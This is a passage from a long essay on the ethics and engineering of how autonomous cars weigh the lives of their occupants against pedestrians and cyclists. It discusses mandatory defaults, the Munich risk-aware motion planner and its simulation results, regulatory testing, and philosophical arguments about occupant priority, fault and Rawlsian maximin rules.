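Some of these comparisons are weak. Paying a ransom encourages more kidnapping, for instance, but a car that swerves does not encourage more emergencies. The size of the loss also matters. Giving up 25 of the remaining 50 lives every year would be very hard to justify, while giving up one life in a decade would be much easier. Bracanović's position is therefore most attractive if dilemmas are extremely rare. But in that case people would have little reason to fear a mandatory setting, and his utilitarian argument against it mostly fails.

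His 2024 article adds an argument from justice. In its example, four partygoers are riding home at dawn when their car must either sacrifice them or hit three construction workers on their way to work. A setting that saves the most lives would spare the partygoers. Bracanović finds this unfair because the setting treats the two groups alike, even though passengers get more out of self-driving cars than pedestrians do, are less exposed to danger, and bear no responsibility for how the car behaves.

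If he is right, the obvious remedy is a mandatory setting that gives people outside the car extra weight. He instead considers software that looks at age, gender, health or number of dependants, and rejects it as discriminatory and probably unworkable. Counting each person outside the car as 1.5 occupants would need none of that information. It would also save the three workers, who would count as 4.5 against the four occupants. A car with no setting would save them only if they happened to be outside its lane.

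In the end, he prefers technology that prevents such emergencies altogether. That preference is uncontroversial, but until the technology works, the car still has to respond to emergencies in some way.

### Required defaults with room to change them

Formosa bases his compromise on research into choice architecture, the way the presentation of options affects what people choose. One of the best-known findings is that people tend to keep the option they start with.

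In a standard example, Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, compared two American states that let drivers choose between a policy with a full right to sue after a crash and a cheaper one with a limited right. In New Jersey, the limited right was the default, and only about 20% of drivers paid for the full one. In Pennsylvania, the full right was the default, and about 75% kept it.

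A required default could therefore give the state much of what it wants from a mandatory setting while letting people who feel strongly choose differently. On the ethical knob, where 0.5 is impartial, a law might require every new car to start at 0.5 and let users choose anything from 0 to 0.6. Someone travelling alone could choose to die rather than kill a child, and someone else could give his own life modestly more weight than the lives of others.

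The limit prevents the worst outcomes, and the default matters mainly when the two sides' risks are close. In the earlier two-outsider game, everyone's risk is r if all cars are impartial. The average risk rises to 1.2r if the default is impartial and a fifth of users switch to full egoism, and to 1.75r if the default is egoist and three quarters keep it. With a limit of 0.6, the average stays at r whatever people choose within the selfish part of the range, because even at 0.6 a car sacrifices one occupant to spare two outsiders.

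People may be less likely to keep a default when the choice concerns their own death than when it concerns insurance. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies and found that defaults had a considerable effect on average, but several of the studies found no significant effect and two found the opposite effect. A maker could also undermine the default by putting a button marked "protect my family" on the first screen, so the law would need to cover the design of the menu as well as the default setting.

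If owners do keep the default, the setting does less for their autonomy, because an owner who never opens the menu has not given the informed consent that Millar wanted. The car could require every buyer to choose before the first trip, but then no default would protect people outside.

Someone must still justify the permitted range. Capping the knob at 0.5 would protect people outside the car but offer nothing to buyers who want extra protection for themselves. Pedestrians can vote for the legislators who set the range, but they have no say when a particular owner moves his car from 0.5 to 0.6.

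### The two proposals in the tunnel

Suppose that in Millar's tunnel, braking hard would still leave a 50% chance of killing the child, and swerving into the wall would have a 40% chance of killing the passenger. The table compares a car that always brakes in its lane with a car under the law just described, first at the default of 0.5 and then at a user setting of 0.6. It also shows the same tunnel with two children, and Lawlor's truck.

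| Situation | Always brakes in lane | Default (0.5) | User's setting (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One child in the lane | Hits the child | Swerves into the wall | Hits the child |
| Two children in the lane | Hits both children | Swerves into the wall | Swerves into the wall |
| Truck ahead, pedestrian on the pavement | Stays in lane | Swerves towards the pavement | Swerves towards the pavement |

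When one child is in the lane, her life may depend on whether the passenger changed a setting, which her parents can't know. A car that always brakes in its lane gives her a 50% chance of dying, but her parents can at least know what it will do and teach her to stay out of the road.

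## Whether driving software can weigh occupants against outsiders

Every proposal so far, except the car that always brakes in its lane, depends on software that can compare the danger to the car's occupants with the danger to people outside. Planning software built for research already makes this comparison. Engineers disagree about whether a car on the road ever needs to make it, and whether the car can estimate the dangers well enough for the comparison to be meaningful.

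### How a planner picks a path

The Munich planner is a convenient example because its code is public. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, his doctoral thesis, describes it in detail. Ten times a second it plans the next two seconds of driving, in four steps:

1. It generates candidate paths by combining different sideways movements with different speeds.
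2. It predicts where everyone else will go. A neural network gives each road user a most likely path with a spread of uncertainty around it, and the planner works out the probability of a collision at each moment.
3. It sorts the candidates by validity. A path that hits something or exceeds the maximum acceptable risk stays in reserve, in case there is nothing better.
4. It gives each of the best remaining paths a cost and drives the cheapest.

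The software scores each path by adding up penalties, normally for risk, lost progress and discomfort. Many planners also penalize sharp steering or leaving the centre of the lane. Traffic law can either rule paths out or add another penalty. Engineers multiply each penalty by a weight, and these weights determine how much delay, for instance, the car will accept to avoid a given risk. If no fully valid path is left, the Munich planner considers only risk.

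### Where a weighting enters

The obvious way for driving software to weigh occupants against outsiders is to multiply the occupant's risk by a coefficient. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a car is passing between a cyclist and a lorry. If it holds its position, the cyclist has a 4 in a million chance of dying and the occupant has a 1 in a million chance. If it moves towards the lorry, the cyclist's risk falls to 1 in a million and the occupant's rises to 3 in a million.

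| Weight of occupant's life relative to cyclist's | Cost of holding position | Cost of moving | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1 + 3 = 4 | Moves |
| 1.5 | 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 | 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 | Tie |
| 2 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 1 + 6 = 7 | Holds position |

Moving lowers the cyclist's risk of death by 3 in a million and raises the occupant's by 2 in a million, so the choice changes from moving to holding position once the occupant's risk is weighted more than 1.5 times as heavily as the cyclist's (0.6 on the ethical knob). Over a million such passes, about four cyclists and one occupant would die if the cars held their position, compared with about one cyclist and three occupants if they moved.

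A car can behave the same way even if nobody wrote a weighting into its code. Suppose the code counts both lives equally but also penalises leaving the centre of the lane, and moving would reduce the total risk by only 1 in a million. If the penalty outweighs that reduction, the car holds its position, just as it would if its engineers had told it to count the occupant double. The engineers may have chosen the penalty only to keep the ride tidy. Geisslinger's planners all include such a penalty, and he found its coefficient by experiment.

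Comfort is a similar case, because only the people inside feel hard braking. A planner that penalizes hard braking makes other people slightly less safe to give the occupants a smoother ride.

Even the way software adds up risks can favour one side. Geisslinger points out that his car calculates its own risk of colliding with every nearby road user, but for each of them it calculates only the risk of colliding with the car. If the planner added these up, the car's occupants would seem to be in more danger than anyone else, and trying to even out the risks would shift risk onto people outside. He avoids this by comparing the risks of individual collisions instead of the totals.

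### The Munich planner's formula and principles

Geisslinger and colleagues measure risk as expected harm, R = p × H (probability times harm), with H on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimated H from American crash data on serious injuries. The main input is how abruptly the crash changes a person's speed. For party A in a collision with party B, that change is:

Δv = v × m_B/(m_A + m_B)

Here v is the speed at which the two approach each other and m is mass. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with her bicycle, and v is 30 km/h, her speed changes by about 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h. An S-shaped curve then converts the change into harm, with separate coefficients for people enclosed by a vehicle and people who aren't. The risk of a path is the highest value of p × H along it.

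The planner combines four principles to distribute these risks:

- The Bayes principle favours the path with the lowest average risk.
- The equality principle favours the path with the smallest differences between people's risks.
- The maximin principle favours the path whose worst possible injury is least severe, however unlikely that injury is.
- The responsibility principle gives less weight to the risk of someone who helped to create the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

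The fifth principle is the maximum acceptable risk, which acts earlier, when the planner sorts the paths.

In the cyclist case, the Bayes principle favours moving because total risk falls from 5 to 4. The equality principle also favours moving, because the gap between the two people's risks narrows from 3 to 2. Maximin favours neither option if a collision would be equally severe either way. If the cyclist has just run a red light and the software counts only half of her risk, total risk is 2 + 1 = 3 for holding position and 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 for moving, so on total risk alone the car stays close to her.

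Geisslinger and colleagues also assign a small responsibility to everyone in a motor vehicle, however well they drive, because heavy vehicles cause most of the danger on the road. This is a weighting in favour of pedestrians and cyclists, although it has a different name in the code.

### What happened in 2,000 simulations

The Munich researchers compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a baseline that did not calculate risk. They used 2,000 simulated scenarios from cities, country roads and motorways. In the original paper, they weighted the principles equally. For the thesis, Geisslinger used weights of 0.53 for Bayes, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin, taken from an online survey of 247 people, mostly young men. He left out responsibility because the simulated traffic could not react to the car.

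The table shows the total harm across all the collisions, counting the worst possible injury as 1. The third row subtracts the thesis's figures for pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users from its figures for all outsiders.

| Harm to | Baseline | Selfish | Ethical |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's occupants | 12.30 | 8.97 | 9.48 |
| Pedestrians, cyclists and similar | 7.75 | 3.41 | 1.50 |
| Other outsiders | 8.63 | 3.16 | 4.23 |
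| Everyone | 28.68 | 15.54 | 15.21 |

Most of the improvement came from calculating risk at all. Even the selfish planner, which ignored cyclists' injuries, more than halved the harm to cyclists and pedestrians, presumably because avoiding a collision protects both parties.

Replacing the selfish planner with the ethical one reduced total harm by only 2%, but changed who suffered it. Harm to pedestrians and cyclists fell by 56%, while harm to the car's occupants rose by 6%. Geisslinger describes this as a shift from vulnerable road users to the car itself. His figures also show that harm to the remaining outsiders, mainly people in other vehicles, rose by about a third, and that they took on twice as much extra harm as the occupants did. A rule meant to protect "outsiders" may therefore protect some of them while increasing harm to others.

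He also tested the principles one at a time. Bayes alone produced the lowest total harm, 14.90. Equality alone produced the least harm to pedestrians and cyclists, 0.89, but it raised the total to 20.24, and nearly all of the increase fell on the car's occupants. A planner can make risks more equal by endangering whoever was safer, which is a good reason not to use equality by itself.

The maximum acceptable risk made a bigger difference than the choice between selfish and ethical planning. With a limit of one in 100,000, the ethical planner's total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00, and each group's share of the harm hardly changed.

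These totals come from few collisions, so the 2% difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also chose many of the scenarios because they were difficult. The other vehicles did not react to the car, so some would drive slowly into the back of it. TUM (2023), the Munich university, announced that it would test the software on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR, but the published results come from simulations.

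The thesis shows that computing a weighting takes little work. Estimating the risks more than doubled the planning time for each path, but applying the ethical principles to those estimates accounted for about 0.1% of the extra work.

### Newer planners

Tolksdorf and colleagues criticize the Munich planner, among others, for estimating risk only from the car's point of view. A car coming out of another driver's blind spot may have an exact planned path, but the other driver doesn't know what it is. Their 2026 planner therefore also estimates how well each road user can predict the car's movements. In one simulated merge, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and otherwise dropped back to a wider one.

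Their results also suggest that occupants would lose little time. The car that minimised the average of its own and others' risk covered about 1% less distance than the selfish car at T-junctions, and sometimes got further in merges. The car that considered only other people's risk covered between 2% and 11% less distance at T-junctions, depending on how predictable it was to those people.

Other researchers would have the software consider more. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) counts policymakers and society among the people a car's path affects, alongside drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, and notes that these groups may rank safety, legality and efficiency differently. This broader approach is probably closer to how people judge driving, but it gives engineers more coefficients to choose.

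### Whether real cars face such choices

Many people who build self-driving cars think the discussion is misguided. David Twohig, who has worked for Waymo, calls the trolley problem a myth because a self-driving car should, in theory, never get into a situation where it cannot prevent an accident, according to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, published in August 2026. The French motoring site questioned this, adding "Vraiment?" ("Really?").

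A car that keeps its distance from everything it sees may still face a crash it can't avoid. In San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. But an unavoidable crash is a dilemma only if the car also has a second option that would hurt somebody else instead, and enough time and grip to take it. Nobody has published a count of such cases from a commercial fleet, and Twohig may well be right that they are extremely rare.

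Another objection is that software cannot know the consequences of a crash beforehand. An undated post on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, argues that a car never chooses whom to kill, only the least dangerous action. It cites Google's early self-driving car, which it describes as avoiding pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and fixed objects last. But that order is itself a weighting, because a car that hits a wall rather than a pedestrian puts its occupants at risk to protect the pedestrian, whether or not it can predict who would die.

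Poor prediction is a more serious problem. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* reports that the car's software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, and could not predict her path. The car's automatic braking was off, so no weighting would have saved her. But software that cannot tell a pedestrian from a vehicle cannot estimate how badly a collision would hurt her. Waymo's current safety record suggests that perception has improved greatly since then, though avoiding a crash is easier than predicting the injuries it would cause.

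Small errors can change the result in the cyclist case. Suppose moving away lowers her risk by 1.5 in a million, half of what the software estimates. A car that weighs both people equally still moves, adding 2 in a million to the occupant's risk. If estimates are often wrong by a factor of two, there is little point in arguing whether the weighting in one manoeuvre should be 1.2 or 1.4. Random errors would largely cancel out over millions of passes, but consistent ones would not.

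Hölzer has a different objection, that dilemmas encourage people to imagine cars that can drive anywhere without help, when real systems work only in the conditions their makers designed them for. He calls this the "ODD fallacy", after "operational design domain", the engineers' term for those conditions. But he also warns that a system that reduces crashes might shift danger from occupants to vulnerable road users, and that the lower total could hide this shift.

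That warning is close to the standard reply to the sceptics, which is that all driving distributes risk, even in a car that never faces a dilemma. The transport researcher Noah Goodall made this reply in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016), which Geisslinger and colleagues cite in support of their approach. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, likewise argued that trolley cases distract from design choices that matter far more morally.

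Some engineers and lawyers would prefer that the car follow a legal duty rather than a calculation. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, the car owes a duty of care to everyone, including a driver who has just run a red light. It must do everything physically possible to avoid hitting him without involving anyone else in the crash, and it does not compare how likely different people are to be injured. This rule is clear in emergencies but less helpful when a car passes a cyclist, since several positions in the lane may be lawful and careful, and some are safer for her than others.

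The sceptics have a good argument against designing cars around the tunnel problem. But they have not shown that a car can avoid weighing its occupants against people outside it, because it has to do so in the cyclist case even without an emergency or knowledge of who will die.

### When the car learns to drive from data

An engineer can at least identify the coefficients in a conventional planner, but some newer systems have far fewer of them. In end-to-end driving, a single neural network takes in camera images and produces a path or steering commands. Tesla said in 2024 that such a network, trained on millions of video clips, had replaced over 300,000 lines of code in its driver-assistance software.

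A network that learns by imitating people will pick up how they divide risk among road users. If the drivers in the recordings squeeze past cyclists to stay clear of lorries, the car will tend to do the same. No line of code contains the weighting, and the company may never have discussed it. The company can still influence the result by choosing which drivers to copy, or by penalising close passes during training.

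Another method, reinforcement learning, lets software practise in simulation and rewards it for driving well. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used it to train software that chooses the car's speed and sideways position. They set a limit, η, on the expected harm to all road users, based on the Munich risk formula. Training looks for the driving policy that does best on:

J − λ(D − η)

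J is the reward for ordinary good driving and D is the expected harm. The multiplier λ rises while D is above the limit, so safety counts for more until the software complies. Developers could favour occupants by giving their injuries more weight in D. Developers also affect the outcome by choosing what the software practises. Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so Li and Okhrin replayed them more often.

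Once training ends, the weighting is spread across the whole network, so there is no single number for the occupant to turn up or down. To offer a personal setting, the developers would have to train the network with many different weightings, make the chosen one an input, and then check that the car behaves sensibly at each.

### Whether an inspector could measure the weighting

Geisslinger considers having regulators check a maker's software either by requiring the company to disclose how it works or by testing how the car behaves. Disclosure might expose trade secrets, and he thinks it is unsuitable for neural networks because people cannot interpret them. Disclosure can also mislead with a conventional planner, because an inspector who found equal weights in the code might not realise that the penalty for leaving the lane centre cancels their effect.

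For behavioural tests, he suggests looking for scenarios in which the different principles, including selfishness, would lead to different paths. In the cyclist case, for example, a car that moves towards the lorry has a weighting below 1.5. The inspector could then reposition the lorry so that moving towards it raises the occupant's risk by 2.5 in a million instead of 2. The car would now move only if its weighting were below 1.2, so if it holds its position, its weighting is between 1.2 and 1.5. More tests would narrow the range.

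The result depends on how accurately the inspector estimates the risks. If moving reduces the cyclist's risk by 2 in a million, not 3, the first test separates cars at a weighting of 1, and an impartial car might not move. The inspector would also need a great many tests, because Geisslinger found that selfish and ethical planners chose almost the same path in most scenes, and that the differences became clear only when he added up the results. In some scenes, however, the paths that different principles favoured were on average more than 10 metres apart after two seconds. A regulator could concentrate on scenes like those, but it would have to keep them secret or change them often so that makers couldn't train their software to pass.

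These tests measure the combined effect of everything that influences how the car treats the cyclist, including the penalty for leaving the lane centre and any prediction errors. That combined effect matters more for her safety than the coefficient in the code. An inspector could find out how much of it comes from protecting the occupant by repeating the tests with an empty robotaxi, provided its software takes account of whether anyone is aboard. An empty car has no occupant to protect, so if it still passes close to the cyclist, the cause must be something else, such as the lane penalty.

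## Whether a car may favour the people inside it

An inspector who found that a car counts its occupants' risk 1.5 times as heavily as a cyclist's would still have to judge whether that weighting is wrong, even after learning who chose it. An occupant could have the right to choose a setting and still choose one that is too selfish, and a legislature can pass an unjust rule.

Much depends on how strong the priority is. A car could favour its occupants in any of these ways:

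- As a tie-breaker, so that it protects them only when the expected harm is the same on both sides.
- By a modest multiplier such as 1.5, so that it still sacrifices them when people outside have much more to lose.
- Absolutely, so that it protects them whatever happens to anyone else.

Even a tie-breaker that favours occupants disadvantages outsiders, because it leaves a pedestrian with no chance of being protected when a coin toss would have given her an even one. Estimated risks are also hardly ever exactly equal. If engineers treat two risks as tied whenever the larger is no more than 1.2 times the smaller, the car will protect its occupant unless the outsider's risk is more than 1.2 times as high, which is the same as weighting the occupant's risk by 1.2.

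Absolute priority for occupants is very hard to defend in a case described by Berkey (2020) in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*. On a cliff road, the driver of a bus with 30 passengers has swerved into the wrong lane to avoid an animal. A self-driving car with one occupant comes round the bend. If the car keeps going, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90% chance of taking the bus over the cliff. If the car drives into the rock face instead, its occupant has a 10% chance of dying and the bus will almost certainly be safe. The expected number of deaths is about 28 if the car keeps going and less than 0.5 if it hits the rock face. The car would keep going only if it counted its occupant at least 275 times as heavily as each person on the bus.

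### Putting your own life first

Most people think a man may refuse to run into a burning house, even if he could save two strangers. Himmelreich similarly thinks people in self-driving cars should sometimes be free to put their own interests first "to some extent". In 1982 the philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed a version of this idea that looks a lot like a weighting, in which each of us may count our own interests more heavily than other people's, up to some limit.

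Another philosopher, Shelly Kagan, soon objected that such a multiplier would also let people harm others for their own benefit. The man who may stay out of the burning house still may not trample two strangers to escape from it. A car that hits a pedestrian so that its occupant avoids a wall has harmed the pedestrian, not just failed to rescue her. Philippa Foot, who introduced the trolley problem, described a trolley driver whose brakes have failed and who must steer into either five workmen or one. Keeling (2019) explains in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* that Foot thought this driver would be killing people whichever way he went. The same is true of a car already heading for somebody.

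Occupants have a much better claim to priority when something other than the car endangers the people outside. Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car could brake and let the crash happen, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, which would kill him but save the crowd. Keeling thinks the car is allowed to brake, because requiring it to kill the motorcyclist would be too demanding. It seems at least as demanding to require a car to drive into the path of a runaway lorry, killing its occupant, to shield people at a crossing. Giving the occupant close to absolute priority may be acceptable in that case, since the car isn't what threatens the people at the crossing.

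Drivers also impose small risks on other people every day for their own convenience, and few of us think that is wrong in itself. This gives some support to a modest multiplier in favour of occupants in everyday driving, at least between people who impose similar risks on each other.

A company seems to have a weaker claim to the same permission. We let people put their own lives first because it is too much to ask them to sacrifice themselves, but nobody at the company is in danger. The legal necessity defence distinguishes between occupant and programmer in much the same way. A company could still act on the occupant's behalf, as a bodyguard does for a client. But a bodyguard may do only what the client could rightly do himself, and only if the client has hired him to do it. An occupant who has never heard of a car's default setting hasn't authorised the company to act for him in this way.

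### Children on board

Parents have a stronger case, because they are obliged, as well as permitted, to protect their children. If a boat is sinking and a mother has time to reach either her own child or two strangers, hardly anyone would expect her to choose the strangers because there are more of them. But she may not push someone else's child off a life raft to make room for her own, and a car that runs over a pedestrian to protect a child inside is closer to the life raft case.

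In Millar's tunnel, a father travelling with his daughter has good reason to want the car to avoid the wall, and the parents of the child in the road have just as good a reason to want the car to hit the wall. Each family is entitled to care more about its own child, but the maker has no such tie to either child and may well have sold a car to both families. If it gave extra weight to children on board, it would have to explain to the parents of the child in the road why their child counted for less.

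A child on board weakens the case for settings that favour people outside, because she has not agreed to the extra risk. That is a good reason to count her equally with a child in the road, but not more.

### What a maker owes its customers

Keeling mentions that the maker might have a special obligation to protect its passengers, which would be another reason to favour occupants. Doctors owe their own patients time and effort that they don't owe to strangers, and people who ride in a self-driving car, like patients, have trusted someone else with their lives.

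But a doctor's duty to her patients does not let her protect them by any means. In Harman's hospital case, a surgeon may not kill a healthy man to save her five patients, however much she owes them. Her duty requires her to do more for them by acceptable means. A carmaker's equivalent duty would be to fit good airbags, test thoroughly and give honest information about how the car behaves. Berkey points out that people usually approve when a firm makes a product safer for its customers, because this rarely makes anyone else less safe. A weighting in favour of occupants protects customers by moving danger onto other people, so that reason for approval doesn't apply.

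The customer and the maker also cannot create the permission by contract. If neither may endanger a cyclist for the other's benefit, signing a sales agreement does not give them that right.

A special obligation to occupants could perhaps still decide a true tie. A hotel lifeguard who sees a guest and a passer-by in equal difficulty may reasonably swim to the guest first. The case for a car favouring its occupants is weaker, because the lifeguard put neither swimmer in danger. If the obligation can justify no more than a tie-breaker, it probably can't justify giving occupants two or three times the weight of people outside.

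### What riders owe the people outside

The main argument on the other side is that riders create the danger. Kauppinen's *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* builds on the philosopher Jeff McMahan's work on self-defence. In McMahan's best-known example, a man who maintains his car well and always drives carefully loses control in a freak accident, and the car heads for a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver if that is the only way to save herself. The driver is blameless, but unlike her, he chose an activity that he knew could endanger others.

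Because the driver is so little at fault, McMahan thinks the pedestrian should share some of the burden if she can. If she could save herself by deflecting the car into a tree, so that the driver lost a leg but lived, she should do that even if she lost a finger. Kauppinen applies the same idea of fairness to software. He argues that, by default, designers should make the higher chance of harm fall on the car's user rather than on an innocent outsider.

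Not every occupant fits this description. A child, for example, has not chosen anything about the trip. Kauppinen accepts that a driver who is the only person able to get a heart attack victim to hospital has a full excuse, and presumably the patient does too. A robotaxi passenger chose the trip, but not the car's speed or its distance from the cyclist. The company chose those and is largely responsible for the risk, but it can bear only a financial loss. So the argument supports giving outsiders some extra weight when the occupants are adults travelling for their own purposes, and less in other cases.

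People outside the car have not consented to the danger it poses. Someone who dislikes a robotaxi's software can refuse the ride, but a pedestrian cannot choose which cars pass her. If self-driving cars hit fewer people than human drivers do, she has good reason to welcome them, but she still has reason to object to a version that endangers her more than necessary.

Pedestrians also lack a protective shell. This matters a great deal, but an impartial car already takes it into account when it compares the risks to each person. Davnall puts the risk in a 30 mph impact at 3% for the driver and 20% for a pedestrian. On those figures, a car that had to hit either a wall or a pedestrian would hit the wall unless it gave the driver's safety more than about 6.7 times the weight of the pedestrian's. Giving the pedestrian extra weight for lacking a shell would count the same fact twice.

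### When safety is for sale

Berkey's objection to occupant priority is mainly about fairness. He expected the first self-driving cars to be luxury goods. If they systematically favoured their occupants, richer people would shift the risks of the road onto people who could afford only ordinary cars. He argues that makers should spread those risks as equally as possible among everyone motor vehicles might harm, unless there is a morally compelling reason to do otherwise, such as reducing total harm.

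He illustrates the problem with a self-driving SUV on a country road. A small car with two people in it has stopped across the SUV's lane, and a truck is approaching in the other lane. The SUV can do one of three things:

- Hit the small car, almost certainly killing its passenger.
- Drive into a concrete wall, with a 2% chance of killing its own occupant and a 30% chance of seriously injuring him.
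- Cut across in front of the truck to the far shoulder, where its occupant risks at most a minor injury. There is a 70% chance that the truck driver then swerves into the small car, and if he does, a 90% chance that both people in it die.

Crossing the road leads to about 1.26 expected deaths, compared with 0.02 for hitting the wall, but a selfish car would still cross. The SUV would probably touch nothing, so its crash record could show no collisions. This is another reason not to rely on crash records to detect a weighting.

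One reply Berkey considers is that makers already sell large SUVs that protect their owners by putting other people at greater risk. He finds this troubling too, because safety relative to other road users should not be for sale. Another reply is that even selfish self-driving cars could make everyone safer than today. For example, they might cut their riders' yearly risk of death from 10 in 100,000 to 1, and everyone else's from 10 to 8, while impartial cars would cut it to 2 for riders and 5 for everyone else. Other people would be safer either way, but they could still complain that selfish cars leave their risk at 8 rather than 5. If buyers would accept only selfish cars, Berkey would prefer those to no self-driving cars at all. He doubts that these are the only options, because makers could explain to buyers how safe impartial cars are.

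He concludes that every firm has a duty not to be the first to sell cars that systematically favour their occupants. Once one firm has done so, he thinks it is probably permissible for the others to follow, because buyers would choose the first firm's cars anyway and a rival that held out would protect nobody.

That exception is too generous if buyers can't tell how a car weighs their lives. A maker that kept its cars impartial would then lose few customers, and its cars would harm fewer outsiders than cars that favour their occupants. The maker might not know whether a rival had started favouring occupants first. The duty to stay impartial therefore seems to last as long as a firm's own restraint protects anyone.

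The spread of robotaxis has weakened Berkey's point about wealth, since people can now ride in a self-driving car for the price of a fare, a possibility he allowed for. But a pedestrian's complaint about occupant priority does not depend on the passenger being rich.

### Fewest deaths, or the best outcome for whoever is worst off

Minimising expected harm counts everyone equally and leaves no room for favouring occupants. Like Gogoll and Müller, Berkey assumes that people can't predict which side of a conflict they will be on, so he thinks the rule also tends to equalise everyone's risks over a lifetime of journeys. Kauppinen would adjust the rule so that trivial harms cannot add up to outweigh a grave one. On this view, a driver who must either permanently damage a cyclist's arm or start a rockslide that wrecks a thousand parked cars should start the rockslide. Likewise, the bruises that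 hard braking gives a busload of passengers should not outweigh a cyclist's broken arm.

Derek Leben's *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017) proposes a different rule. It draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would agree to if they didn't know who they would turn out to be. Rawls thought they would choose maximin, the rule that makes the worst position as good as possible. In Leben's version, the software estimates each person's chance of survival under each manoeuvre, then picks the manoeuvre whose lowest chance is highest.

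Contissa and colleagues tested Leben's rule on an example. If a car goes straight, one pedestrian has a 0.9 risk of death. If it swerves, three passers-by each have a 0.6 risk. A car that minimises expected deaths goes straight, because that leads to 0.9 expected deaths, while swerving leads to 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Under Leben's rule the car swerves, because the lowest chance of survival is 0.4 if it swerves and only 0.1 if it goes straight. Twice as many people can then be expected to die.

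Contissa and colleagues doubt that anyone in Rawls's position would agree to this rule. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the four people has a 22.5% chance of dying if the car goes straight (0.9/4) and a 45% chance if it swerves (1.8/4). They add that it makes little difference to someone who dies whether her risk beforehand was 0.9 or 0.6. They find the rule more plausible, though very debatable, when injuries differ in severity, since it might be fairer for three people each to lose the use of one leg than for one person to lose the use of both.

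Leben (2019) objects in *Ethics for Robots* that this kind of averaging lets benefits to many people outweigh the suffering of one. That worry is fair when one person would lose far more than each of the others, but it is much less convincing here, because each of the three passers-by could also die. The pedestrian's claim that she is in the greatest danger has some force, but hardly enough to justify doubling the expected deaths.

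The book also changes what happens in a tie. Under the 2017 version, a car that was certain to kill either one person or three could choose at random. The later version compares the worst-off person on each side, then the next worst-off, and so on, so the car saves the three. But this helps only if the risks are exactly equal. If going straight gave one person a 0.90 risk of death and swerving gave a hundred people a 0.89 risk each, the car would swerve into the hundred.

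Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) describes a case in which such a small difference saves the occupant. Four pedestrians would each have a 5% chance of surviving if the car hit them, and the passenger would have a 1% chance if it hit a wall instead. Leben's rule protects the passenger, even though this raises the expected deaths from 0.99 to 3.8. If the two percentages were reversed, it would protect the pedestrians. Real software could easily get a difference of four percentage points wrong.

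The table shows whom the car protects in four conflicts. The percentages are each person's risk of death if the car doesn't protect their side.

| Outsiders' risk / occupants' risk | Fewest expected deaths | Leben's rule | Occupants × 1.5 | Absolute priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 90% / three at 60% | Occupants | Outsider | Occupants | Occupants |
| Three at 60% / one at 90% | Outsiders | Occupant | Outsiders | Occupant |
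| One at 50% / one at 40% | Outsider | Outsider | Occupant | Occupant |
| 31 at 90% / one at 10% (the bus) | Outsiders | Outsiders | Outsiders | Occupant |

Leben's rule has no built-in preference for either side. In city traffic it would usually protect pedestrians, who tend to be the least likely to survive, even when several occupants would be in nearly as much danger.

It also gives more protection to people who have protected themselves less. An occupant without a seat belt is less likely to survive hitting a wall, so the car becomes more likely to hit a pedestrian instead. Leben replies that these dilemmas are too rare for anyone to give up a seat belt or helmet because of them. He is surely right, but it is still unfair to put the pedestrian at greater risk because the occupant was careless.

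### When the pedestrian is at fault

Kauppinen thinks that responsibility for a danger can matter more than the number of people it threatens. In his example, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath, where a man is walking back to work. Kauppinen says she should not, even though three people may die instead of one. The students don't deserve to die, but they made the choice that put somebody at risk, and the man had no part in that choice.

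In a variant of this case, the truck's own driver takes the place of the man on the footpath, and she could save the students by hitting a wall. She took on a little responsibility for the danger by choosing to drive, but the students have far more, and here their greater fault is a reason to favour the person inside the vehicle.

Taking fault into account temporarily changes how much each person's risk counts. If the Munich planner halves the risk of a cyclist who has run a red light, it in effect gives the occupant's risk twice the weight of the cyclist's for that encounter. Suppose a pedestrian crossing against the lights has a 60% risk of death, which the planner halves to 30%. The car still swerves if doing so gives its occupant a 20% risk of death, but not if the risk is 40%. The discount should also apply to occupants who have told the car to exceed the speed limit or taken off their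 seat belts, because they have a weaker claim to its protection.

A car can often detect that a pedestrian has crossed against the lights, but it may not be able to detect the reason. The pedestrian may be six years old, confused, or running from someone. The child in Millar's tunnel tripped. Kauppinen thinks human drivers are better at such judgements, and that this is a reason to limit self-driving where cars mix closely with people, though it must be weighed against the lives that automation saves. That balance now looks heavily in favour of automation, because Waymo's cars injure so few pedestrians and a human driver can work out so little in the last second before a crash. A cautious maker would program the car to give slightly less weight to the safety of adults who have clearly broken the rules, and to make no such reduction in uncertain cases.

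None of this supports a permanent preference for occupants. Most cyclists a car passes are riding lawfully, and a default that gives less weight to their risk treats them as if they had done something wrong.

### Putting outsiders first

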